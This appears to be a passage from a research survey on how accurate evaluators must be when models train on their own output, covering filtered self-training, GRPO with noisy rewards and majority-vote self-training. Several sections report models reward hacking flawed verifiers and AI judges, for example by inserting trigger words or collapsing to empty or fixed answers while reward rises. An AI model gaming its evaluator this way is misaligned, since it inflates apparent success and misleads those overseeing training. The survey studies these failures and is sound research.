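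A simple calculation shows the pattern. Suppose each round leaves 80% of the distance to the filter's estimate, data is unlimited, and the first model's squared error averages 1 with no preferred direction. After k rounds the average squared error is

(1 − 0.8^k)²Δ² + 0.8^(2k)

| Filter's bias (Δ) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 |
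| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.80 | 2.25 |

With a bias of 0.5, the error falls to a minimum of 0.20 after about seven rounds, then slowly rises to 0.25. With a bias of 1.5, the model improves for two rounds, then worsens until its error is more than twice what it was at the start. The long-run error is the squared bias, Δ², so the loop improves the model in the long run only if Δ² is smaller than the first model's squared error. The same filter can therefore improve a weak model and damage a strong one. Yi and colleagues show that making the filter stricter changes how fast the model converges but not its long-run error.

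This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, whose theory allows an imperfect filter to produce a perfect model. But their theory assumes that the filter errs at random among correct labels and among incorrect ones, and random mistakes cancel out in a large dataset. A biased filter's mistakes all lean the same way, so more data does not remove them. Yi and colleagues object that treating a generator's errors as random label noise ignores how real errors depend on the input. Their account is the safer one to assume for a loop that runs for many rounds, since the evidence on AI judges suggests that their mistakes are shared and exploitable.

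Their experiments show the predicted early gain and plateau. One experiment trained an image model on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a filter rated best. The model's FID (lower is better) reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the filter had learned from those same 60,000 images and passed some of that information on to the model. Filters trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or to decline, and quality fell sharply without a filter. In a test with news summaries, a small language model improved for several rounds and then levelled off.

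Filters based on preference behave similarly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining only on preferred outputs drives the average preference score to its maximum and the variation in scores to zero. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, where the preferred class, aeroplanes, filled a growing share of the output. Tampering with 20% of the preference comparisons could steer the loop toward other outputs, and adding a limited amount of real data did not correct the shift.

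The same pull can stabilise a loop if it is towards the truth. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to select samples that bring the next model's parameters closer to those estimated from data labelled as good, so their target is only as accurate as the labelled data.

Han and colleagues claim that this makes the error vanish even if the number of samples per round stays constant, whereas earlier work without a filter required more samples each round. But their proof assumes that the random error added each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires a growing number of samples. If each round keeps 80% of the existing error and adds fresh noise with a constant variance, the squared error settles at about 2.8 times that variance. The filter still prevents the unlimited growth that occurs without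 it.

### Weak outside data

A filter can only choose among the answers the model produces, so if the model never solves a problem, even a perfect filter has no correct answers to keep. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that an outside source of answers can fill this gap as long as the share of its answers that are correct is above zero.

In each round of this procedure, the model tries each problem several times, and an exact check keeps a correct answer if there is one. The outside source then answers the unsolved problems and gets a share β of them right. The next model trains on these unchecked answers and everything collected so far. Once the model has seen a correct answer, it can reproduce that answer in later attempts, and the check then adds it to the training data permanently.

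According to Amin and colleagues' bound, 74 rounds are enough to reach 99% accuracy if 10% of the outside answers are correct, and 731 rounds are enough if only 1% are. The proof assumes that a model can fit its training data perfectly, including answers that rarely appear in it. They expect that real models would need some minimum share of outside answers in the data.

They tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The outside source was a copy of the original model with a fixed number of attempts to spread over the unsolved problems. After five rounds:

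| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% |
| Own answers, correct ones only | 37.1% |
| Own correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6% |
| Own correct answers plus outside answers, half of them wrong | 43.8% |

One round of training on human-written solutions reached 36.9%. On a smaller set of programming problems, training on filtered data again beat training on all the data, but outside answers did not clearly change test scores.

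A loop with an exact check also does not necessarily lose variety. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a program-writing model on its own verified output for two rounds, and the number of different working programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1.

Amin and colleagues do not settle what happens when checks are imperfect, and small errors could matter a lot. For 7,000 problems and β = 10%, their proof requires about 175 attempts per problem in each round. If a check had a 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, it would accept at least one wrong answer to 97% of the problems that the model cannot solve. Those answers would then enter the training data as correct.

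## How wrong can a reward be before reinforcement learning goes backwards?

Training on filtered data uses only the answers the evaluator accepts. Reinforcement learning also makes the rejected ones less likely, so it can tolerate a worse evaluator. In theory, any evaluator with a positive J is good enough. Experiments broadly support this when the evaluator's mistakes are random, but training can stall or collapse when the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

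### One step of group-normalised training

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. For each question, a step of GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The evaluator gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
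4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the evaluator accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts six, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

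### The equation of motion

*Rate or Fate?* derives how fast the error changes. Let e be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. The average reward is the true-positive rate (TPR) for right answers and the false-positive rate (FPR) for wrong ones, so the two averages differ by J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ.

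The update acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = ln[e/(1 − e)]. A wrong answer with advantage A moves z in proportion to (1 − e)A, and a right answer moves it in proportion to −eA. The model produces these with probabilities e and 1 − e, so the average change in z is proportional to −e(1 − e)J/σ. A small change in z changes e by e(1 − e) times as much, which gives

de/dt = −η(J/σ)·e²(1 − e)²

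Here η is the learning rate and σ² = a(1 − a), where a = TPR − J·e is the share of answers that the evaluator accepts. For any e between 0 and 1, everything except J is positive. The error therefore shrinks towards 0 if J is positive and grows towards 1 if J is negative. If J is zero, the error changes only through drift.

Biologists use nearly the same equation for natural selection. In the replicator equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. In GRPO, kinds of answer replace types, and the advantage replaces fitness. The extra factor e(1 − e) makes GRPO slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In the theory, the most common correct approach also crowds out other correct approaches, so the model's answers become less varied as it becomes more accurate.

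According to the paper, when J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends ("rate, not fate"). The equation implies that training with an evaluator that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones takes about five times as many steps as training with a perfect evaluator to reduce the error from 60% to 10%.

The slogan no longer holds if training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that pulls the model back towards its starting version. The penalty adds the term −βe(1 − e)(z − z₀) to the equation, where β is its strength and z₀ is the starting log-odds. The error settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. With β at a tenth of η and a starting error of 60%, it settles at about 8.5% with a perfect evaluator and at about 35% with the 80%/60% evaluator. The penalty also prevents complete collapse when J is negative.

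### The coding experiment

*Rate or Fate?* tests the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems, groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Unit tests (short programs that check a solution's output) marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers randomly flipped these marks at chosen rates. They trained five models per setting for 1,410 steps and measured how many of 594 new problems each model solved on the first attempt. The starting model solved 12.8%.

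| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The claim about outcomes remains untested because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped.

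The decline at J = −0.1 was also far faster than the equation predicts. At an accuracy of 13%, this evaluator should move the model about 15 times more slowly than a perfect one. Yet the model lost almost all its ability in the time the perfect evaluator took to add 8 points. The paper suggests that worsening models may write answers that exceed the length limit, which automatically get no reward and may push J down further.

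The two settings with J = 0.3 learn at different speeds because σ differs. When most answers are wrong, false positives make the rewards more variable, which shrinks the advantages. At 13% accuracy, the equation predicts that the setting with only false negatives learns about 2.3 times as fast as the other. The order reverses once the model is right more than half the time, so in theory false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on hard questions, and less on easy ones.

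### Why a filter can fail where GRPO succeeds

Take the case in which filtering failed earlier, with an evaluator that accepts 80% of right and 60% of wrong answers and a generator that errs 60% of the time. Treating 1,000 answers as a single GRPO group gives:

| Answers | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 320 | +0.69 | +220 |
| Right, rejected | 80 | −1.46 | −117 |
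| Wrong, accepted | 360 | +0.69 | +247 |
| Wrong, rejected | 240 | −1.46 | −350 |

GRPO strengthens the 360 accepted wrong answers, but the penalties on the 240 rejected ones outweigh the gain. Overall, right answers gain 103 and wrong ones lose 103.

Filtering fails here only if a single round of training on a narrow majority of wrong answers makes the model consistently answer wrongly. GRPO takes small steps and samples new answers after each one, so a temporary majority of wrong answers does not determine the result.

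Like a filter, GRPO cannot strengthen a right answer that the model never gives. If the model is right 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer. Such a group leaves the model unchanged if the evaluator is perfect, but a noisy evaluator rewards some of the wrong answers at random, which makes the model drift.

### Mistakes that are not independent

The equation assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are independent of everything except whether the answer is right. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) relaxed this assumption in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and in some runs inverted all the test results in a group with a fixed probability. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89% reached by clean training, though losses of 3 or 4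 points are within the uncertainty. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and at 40%, where J is still 0.2, the score dropped substantially.

The way errors clustered also seemed to affect final scores. At a 10% error rate, J is 0.8 whether the errors affect whole groups or single answers, but final scores were 88.3% when whole groups were inverted, 86.3% when the errors hit individual answers and 85.2% when they hit individual test results. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but over many groups the correct ones outweigh the reversed ones. Scattered errors change which answers in a group look best. The settings with errors in individual answers and individual test results had only two runs each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

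Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for some questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4.

A wrong answer key does more damage than its effect on the average J suggests. It rejects every right answer to that question and accepts a particular wrong one, so J is negative on that question even if it is high overall. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, from 1.5 points below clean training at 10% to 9.8 points below at 100%. Earlier work had reported smaller losses, but at least 16% of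 the "wrong" keys in its dataset were right.

They found similar damage from real human errors. Of 600 sampled training examples for writing database queries, 62% had mistakes. Models trained on the originals were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

Two of their results do not fit the J theory, one better than it predicts and one worse. When every answer key was wrong, J was negative everywhere, but the model still did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It probably learned the format, which helps on any question, along with wrong answers that each apply to only one question. When the keys were random numbers, J was close to zero and the theory predicts drift, but the model ended well below its starting accuracy.

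Random rewards can also appear to work. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on newer problems, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's limits on update size strengthen behavior the model already had, and another is that the model had already been trained on the test problems.

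### Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger

The clearest evidence against "speed, not outcome" comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which both went from about 20% to 90% accuracy with a perfect evaluator. They then gave the evaluator specific flaws:

| Flaw in the evaluator | Result |
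|---|---|
| Random errors | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy stalls at 64% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

The last two figures are for OLMo, which reached 85.6% with the perfect evaluator. False negatives caused little lasting harm, even when the evaluator initially rejected nearly every correct answer, because the models learned to avoid them. Qwen started answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

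The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different ways of answering. A model that wrote "Certainly" still worked through the sum, whereas one that wrote "python" produced code it could not run and then made up a result. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word phrases as triggers and found that two properties largely determined the outcome: how often the phrase initially appeared, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases linked to bad answers led to collapse if they were common and disappeared if they were rare.

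A low initial error rate did not prevent poor results. An evaluator that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for such errors to spread. They assume that the evaluator accepts every right answer and a fixed set of wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. This share grows if

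(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make right answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can reinforce their own spread. The first is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers.

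In the simplest case, the model chooses between one right answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The condition then becomes 2q − 1 > 0, so hacks take over if they make up more than half of the accepted answers and die out if they make up less. This is the same threshold as for a majority vote. J is not enough to tell whether hacks will take over. If 10% of answers are right, 15% are hacks and 75% are rejected, J is 0.83, but hacks still take over because they make up 60% of the accepted answers. In a real model, the same parameters affect many answers, so the threshold can be higher or lower than one half.

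Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is identical whether the accepted answers are all right or include hacks, so detecting hacks requires outside checks on some answers. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect evaluator at every tenth step was enough to turn a stalled run into a slow one, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

### Training on leaky tests

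Those flaws were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied flaws in tests that developers use. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data. MBPP provides about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. One group of models trained on these leaky tests, and another trained on the same 250 problems with about 105 extra tests per problem instead. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

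The models trained on leaky tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the others on new problems, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, also showed no meaningful average loss. The leaky tests did inflate the training reward, by 8.4 points for the Qwen model.

Training did not amplify the errors either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat in the Qwen and Llama models and declined slightly in the DeepSeek model. New 800-step runs with Llama and DeepSeek showed no growth, although the Llama runs could have missed a moderate rise. J was well above zero on average, so the theory correctly predicts no amplification. It also predicts that wrong programs gradually disappear, but this happened in only one of the three families.

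The false positive rate varies widely around the average from problem to problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On the problems this check flagged as leaky, 46% of the programs that earned a reward during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of these false positives. Only about half of the false positives had real bugs, because the extra tests also have faults.

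The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have kept existing bugs rather than taught new ones. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed buggy programs were different. The result may be so much milder than the "python" collapse because there was no single habit for the model to learn. Larger models trained for longer might still learn one.

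### Where AI judges fall

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well 28 models judge an answer when they can see the correct one. Half of the 2,000 test answers are right, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a J of 0.92, and GPT-4o had 0.86. Among small models, Llama-3.2-3B had 0.22 and Llama-3.2-1B had −0.12, the only negative value.

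On a harder set, the best judges were right 88% of the time, which is numerically close to the main result. However, 71% of the answers in that set are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would be right 71% of the time with a J of zero. Llama-3.3-70B, which had a J of 0.67 on the main set, was right only 55% of the time.

Error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, including those of the three mathematics evaluators mentioned in earlier sections, give a similar picture. The last column uses the equation of motion to estimate how many steps training needs to reduce the error from 60% to 10%, compared with a perfect evaluator:

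| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 93.2% | 10.3% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Weak AI judge, science criteria | 95.6% | 19.8% | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| AI judge, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 2.2 |

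If only J mattered, all five would be good enough, and the worst would roughly double the amount of training needed. But in actual training, according to Gupta and Joshi, VerifyBench found that judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a balanced set, these accuracies correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.84, so the practical threshold in that experiment was far above zero.

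Plesner and colleagues saw a similar split when they replaced the unit tests with AI judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 87%, close to the 90% peak of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of right answers, but wrong answers made up a larger share of what the smaller judge accepted. They did only one training run with each judge.

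Models can quickly learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps. The weak medical judge in the table had an average J of 0.83, but by the end of training the model had not met 65% of the criteria that the judge newly credited. The average J covers all the answers a model gives, but training depends on the ones that are becoming more common.

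### When the model judges itself

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, which is a particular problem when it grades its own work. Zhang asked two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell their own right programs from wrong ones that had passed the leaky tests. Given one of each, they would rank the right program higher only 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On similar bugs from the small Qwen model, the figures were 89% and 79%. An accept-or-reject rule based on the weaker rankings would normally have a J of at most 0.23 to 0.28.

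The two models judged each other's programs about as badly as their own, so leniency towards their own work does not seem to be the cause. Strong models' bugs may be harder to spot, in which case a better generator needs a better judge. These cases were also unusually difficult, since every wrong program had already passed some tests.

Several methods use the model's own confidence as the reward. Accuracy can improve at first, but Gupta and Joshi report that every such reward eventually led to collapse in training on large datasets, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Updating the judge along with the model may only delay this. In one study, the model began after about 100 steps to exploit a judge that was a fixed copy of itself, while a judge updated with the model kept working for all 150 steps of the experiment. In longer runs by other researchers, training with an updated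 judge also collapsed.

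## How accurate must a model be to learn from its own answers?

When a model trains on its own answers without an answer key or a judge, the starting accuracy it needs depends mainly on how its mistakes are distributed. If the mistakes are spread over many different answers, 30% accuracy can be enough. If the model keeps making the same mistake on a question, it needs to be right more than half the time. On tasks that get harder every round, even 98% accuracy can be too low.

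### A classifier that trains itself

The clearest mathematical guarantee concerns a classifier that sorts points into two classes. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) assume that each class forms a round cloud, densest at its centre, and that the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. The classifier is a direction with a boundary at right angles to it, and it labels each point according to which side of the boundary the point is on. In each step, it labels a fresh batch of points, treats the labels as correct and turns slightly to fit them with more confidence. The best possible classifier points from one centre to the other.

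Their theorem applies if the starting error is at most

C = R²/(72·C_ℓ·U′)

Here R and U′ describe how dense the clouds are near their centres, and C_ℓ depends on the training objective. The classifier's error then gets within any chosen ε of the best possible error, using roughly d/ε² unlabelled points, where d is the number of input features. For bell-shaped clouds, C is at most about 0.0016, so the proof covers only classifiers that are already more than 99.8% accurate.

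That is a limit of the proof, and the loop itself can improve the classifier from a higher starting error. With unlimited data, the average step turns the classifier towards the best direction whenever the angle between them is below 90°, which is equivalent to an error below 50%. The threshold is the same as for the classifier trained on filtered data, again because the correctly labelled points outweigh the mislabelled ones as long as they are the majority. Near 50%, the average step is so small that chance variation in a finite batch can outweigh it.

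The classifier improves because the gap between the clouds shows where the boundary belongs. Its own labels contain no new information about the classes. Frei and colleagues note that when the clouds are bell-shaped, other methods can find the two groups without any labels. The starting classifier mainly settles which group is which, and the number of labelled examples needed to train it does not depend on the final accuracy. A model has no comparable gap to learn from when right and wrong answers look equally natural.

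### When a student can correct its teacher

A strong student model often ends up more accurate than the weaker teacher model whose labels it learns from. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace this to teacher mistakes that the student cannot copy without also getting other examples wrong. Their two main assumptions are that the student usually gives similar examples the same label, and that the examples the teacher mislabels have many correctly labelled neighbours. The teacher must also be right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class.

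A simplified version of the argument shows what these assumptions do. Suppose the teacher is wrong on a share α of the examples. If the student copies a share u of those mistakes, it also mislabels a share cu of the examples that the teacher got right, because they are neighbours. The student then disagrees with the teacher on a share

α(1 − u) + (1 − α)cu

Training minimises this disagreement. If c is greater than α/(1 − α), the minimum is at u = 0, where the student corrects every mistake. This means c must exceed 0.25 if the teacher errs 20% of the time, and 0.67 if it errs 40% of the time. A worse teacher is good enough if its mistakes are more isolated.

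The type of student also matters. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes, but one that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rule.

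To improve by training on its own answers, a model needs labels that are better than its typical answer, since it can already reproduce its most probable ones. Voting is the usual way to get these better labels.

### Why 30% can be enough

When a question has many possible answers, the vote goes to the most common one. The right answer does not need a majority, only a larger share than any single wrong answer:

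| Right answer's share | Largest wrong answer's share | Remaining answers | Chance that 64 votes pick the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | six more wrong answers at 10% each | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | none | 95% |
| 30% | 35% | many rare wrong answers | 31% |

The model in the first row is right half as often as the one in the second, but its votes give slightly better labels. In the third row, as in the two-answer case, more votes make a wrong label more likely.

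For the same reason, average accuracy is a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a model that was right 60% of the time overall, but only 40% on the harder half of the questions, ended at 50%. If its mistakes on the harder half had been spread over many different answers, voting could have raised the average to 100%. Hard questions are the main risk. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

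Chance also affects which answer the model learns when two answers are close. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) analyses how training on majority votes makes the model settle on one answer to each question. In one example, the answer that started in second place won 30% of 4,000 runs. In nine out of ten runs, the lead last changed long before the point at which the model typically settled on an answer. A model can therefore start on the right side of the threshold for a question and still learn the wrong answer.

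Scattered mistakes also limit the damage when the vote picks a wrong answer. *CoRE* (2026) explains that most other wrong answers still differ from that label, so the reward correctly penalises them. When mistakes concentrate on one answer, the reward favours that answer and penalises the right one.

### When voters share their mistakes

Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and adding more models brings this close to 100%. Now suppose the models all share a misconception on 20% of the questions, and their mistakes are independent on the rest. If each model is still right 70% of the time overall, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more models can't raise that above 80%.

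This problem is extreme when all the answers come from a single model, since they all reflect what that model has learned. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a small image-and-text model that repeatedly trained on the consensus of seven of its own answers. Its accuracy fell, possibly because the seven answers were nearly identical and the vote just repeated the model's early mistakes.

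### The error avalanche

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) studied loops in which the problems get harder every round. Most of their models had only 14 million parameters. Each model first learned from correct solutions to easy problems, such as adding numbers of up to 16 digits. It then answered slightly harder problems, trained on its own answers together with all the earlier data, and repeated the process with harder problems.

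On some tasks this worked without any filter. When the digits were written in reverse order, which makes addition easier for this kind of network, a model that had learned from numbers of up to 16 digits reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. On other tasks, the loop failed unless something removed bad answers:

| Task | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in normal digit order | accuracy collapses after a few rounds | over 98% accurate up to 70 digits |
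| Multiplication | 13.7% accurate on 6-digit by 6-digit problems after 7 rounds | near-perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest paths through mazes | labels deteriorate until the loop collapses | paths lengthen from 9 steps to 30 |

For addition, the filter removed answers that were much shorter than the longest one in the batch, because the models often dropped digits. The maze experiment used voting, and the multiplication experiment used both methods.

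Lee and colleagues call the failures an "error avalanche". Mistakes in the answers to n-digit problems lower the next model's accuracy on problems with n + 1 digits, and that model's answers become the training data for the following round. Even if every round keeps 99% of the previous round's accuracy, only 55% of the original accuracy is left after 60 rounds.

This requires much higher accuracy than voting on a fixed set of questions does. In one experiment, ten models learned addition up to 10 digits and then trained on their own 11-digit answers. For models with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit problems, more of this data led to worse results. Above 98%, the amount of data had no clear effect. When Lee and colleagues let models skip ahead to speed up training, they only allowed problem sizes on which the model was more than 99% accurate. They could check this because they had the correct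 answers, which a developer normally would not have.

To find out how many mistakes would start an avalanche of errors, one experiment added artificial mistakes to the reverse-addition data at round 5 or round 20 and ran the loop for five more rounds. Some mistakes replaced the answer with a random number of the same length. Others imitated the model's own errors by changing some of the last three digits by one, dropping digits near the end, or both. Accuracy held until the noise passed a certain level, then crashed. The models tolerated more noise at round 20 than at round 5. One likely reason is that models could handle larger jumps in difficulty after more rounds, which left them a larger safety margin.

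In a separate test, the researchers replaced the newest batch's answers with random numbers at various rates after eight rounds, and the model still performed well when 80% of that batch was wrong. Data containing the model's own mistakes gave worse results than randomly corrupted data of similar accuracy. As with voting, this is probably because random errors have nothing in common, while a thousand answers that all drop a digit near the end teach the model a consistent wrong rule.

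The models' accuracy on problems they had previously got wrong fell further over later rounds, even in loops where they kept improving on harder problems. A model can apparently memorise individual errors without applying them to other problems.

### Voting across separately trained models

The most effective remedy was a vote among models trained from different random starting points. On multiplication of 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, five such models were right 31% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues kept an answer only if at least four of the five agreed on it, and 93.3% of the answers they kept were correct, because models that make different mistakes rarely give the same wrong 11-digit product.

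The drawback is that many questions go unanswered. If the five models had been equally accurate and independent, at least four would have been right on only 3.5% of the problems. This matters little for automatically generated arithmetic, but it could be a serious problem where questions are scarce.

The vote also worked only as long as the models stayed different. When all five trained on the same self-generated data, they did worse on harder problems than when each generated its own. Starting them from the same random seed made little difference if they later trained on separate data. A single model that generated five times as much data, without a vote, did worse than one that generated less.

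In the maze experiments, unanimous agreement among three models kept the labels more than 99.7% accurate as the mazes grew. A program that checked whether each move was allowed and the path ended in the right place did about as well. But arithmetic problems and mazes each have exactly one right answer, and the models had already learned the correct method on easy cases. Language models trained separately on much the same text may share many more mistakes.

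### Language models that train on their own majority answers

Reinforcement learning can treat a model's majority answer as correct and reward each answer that matches it. He et al. prove that, under their assumptions, the model converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, so it would end up wrong on any question where that answer was wrong. Yet models often improve more than this would allow, including on questions they got wrong at first.

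Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this in terms of whole batches of questions. All questions share the model's parameters, and in a batch of 64 or more, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The rest comes from the other questions. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of them.

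What matters in this theory is whether the wrong labels push the parameters in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters by flipping some of the correct rewards. They flipped them either at random or by a rule based on length, which penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then compared the direction of the update with that of an update based on correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite:

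| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Random flips shorten the average step without changing its direction, multiplying its length by J = 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. The same number of mistakes can reverse the update if they follow a shared rule. The model's own majority labels behaved like random flips. They changed 7.5% of the rewards but left the direction the same within the margin of error.

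However, similar training steps produced different results. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps, once with majority labels and once with correct ones. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct labels. But the share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, and to 84.5% with correct labels. Training on majority labels mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently.

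Training did correct some wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a right one at the end, about three times as many as chance would produce. These problems were not in the training set, so the improvement came from learning on other questions. The threshold for a single question is therefore less strict than the voting example suggests, if the model is right on enough related questions.

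This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from short runs with one model. Even over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, errors added up slightly faster than independent errors would. The researchers expect majority labels to fail when one misconception affects many questions, or when the model trains repeatedly on the same questions.

### Collapse to a fixed reply

Wang and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The accuracy of the majority labels stayed close to zero throughout training. The share of attempts that gave the majority answer still rose to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero. Someone who could see only the reward would have thought training was going well.

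In the most extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" almost every time, even though that was correct for only about 2.4% of the questions. Although the model started at 44.0% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 2.4% while its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. When the researchers applied the update only to the reasoning before the final answer, accuracy stayed close to that of training with correct labels.

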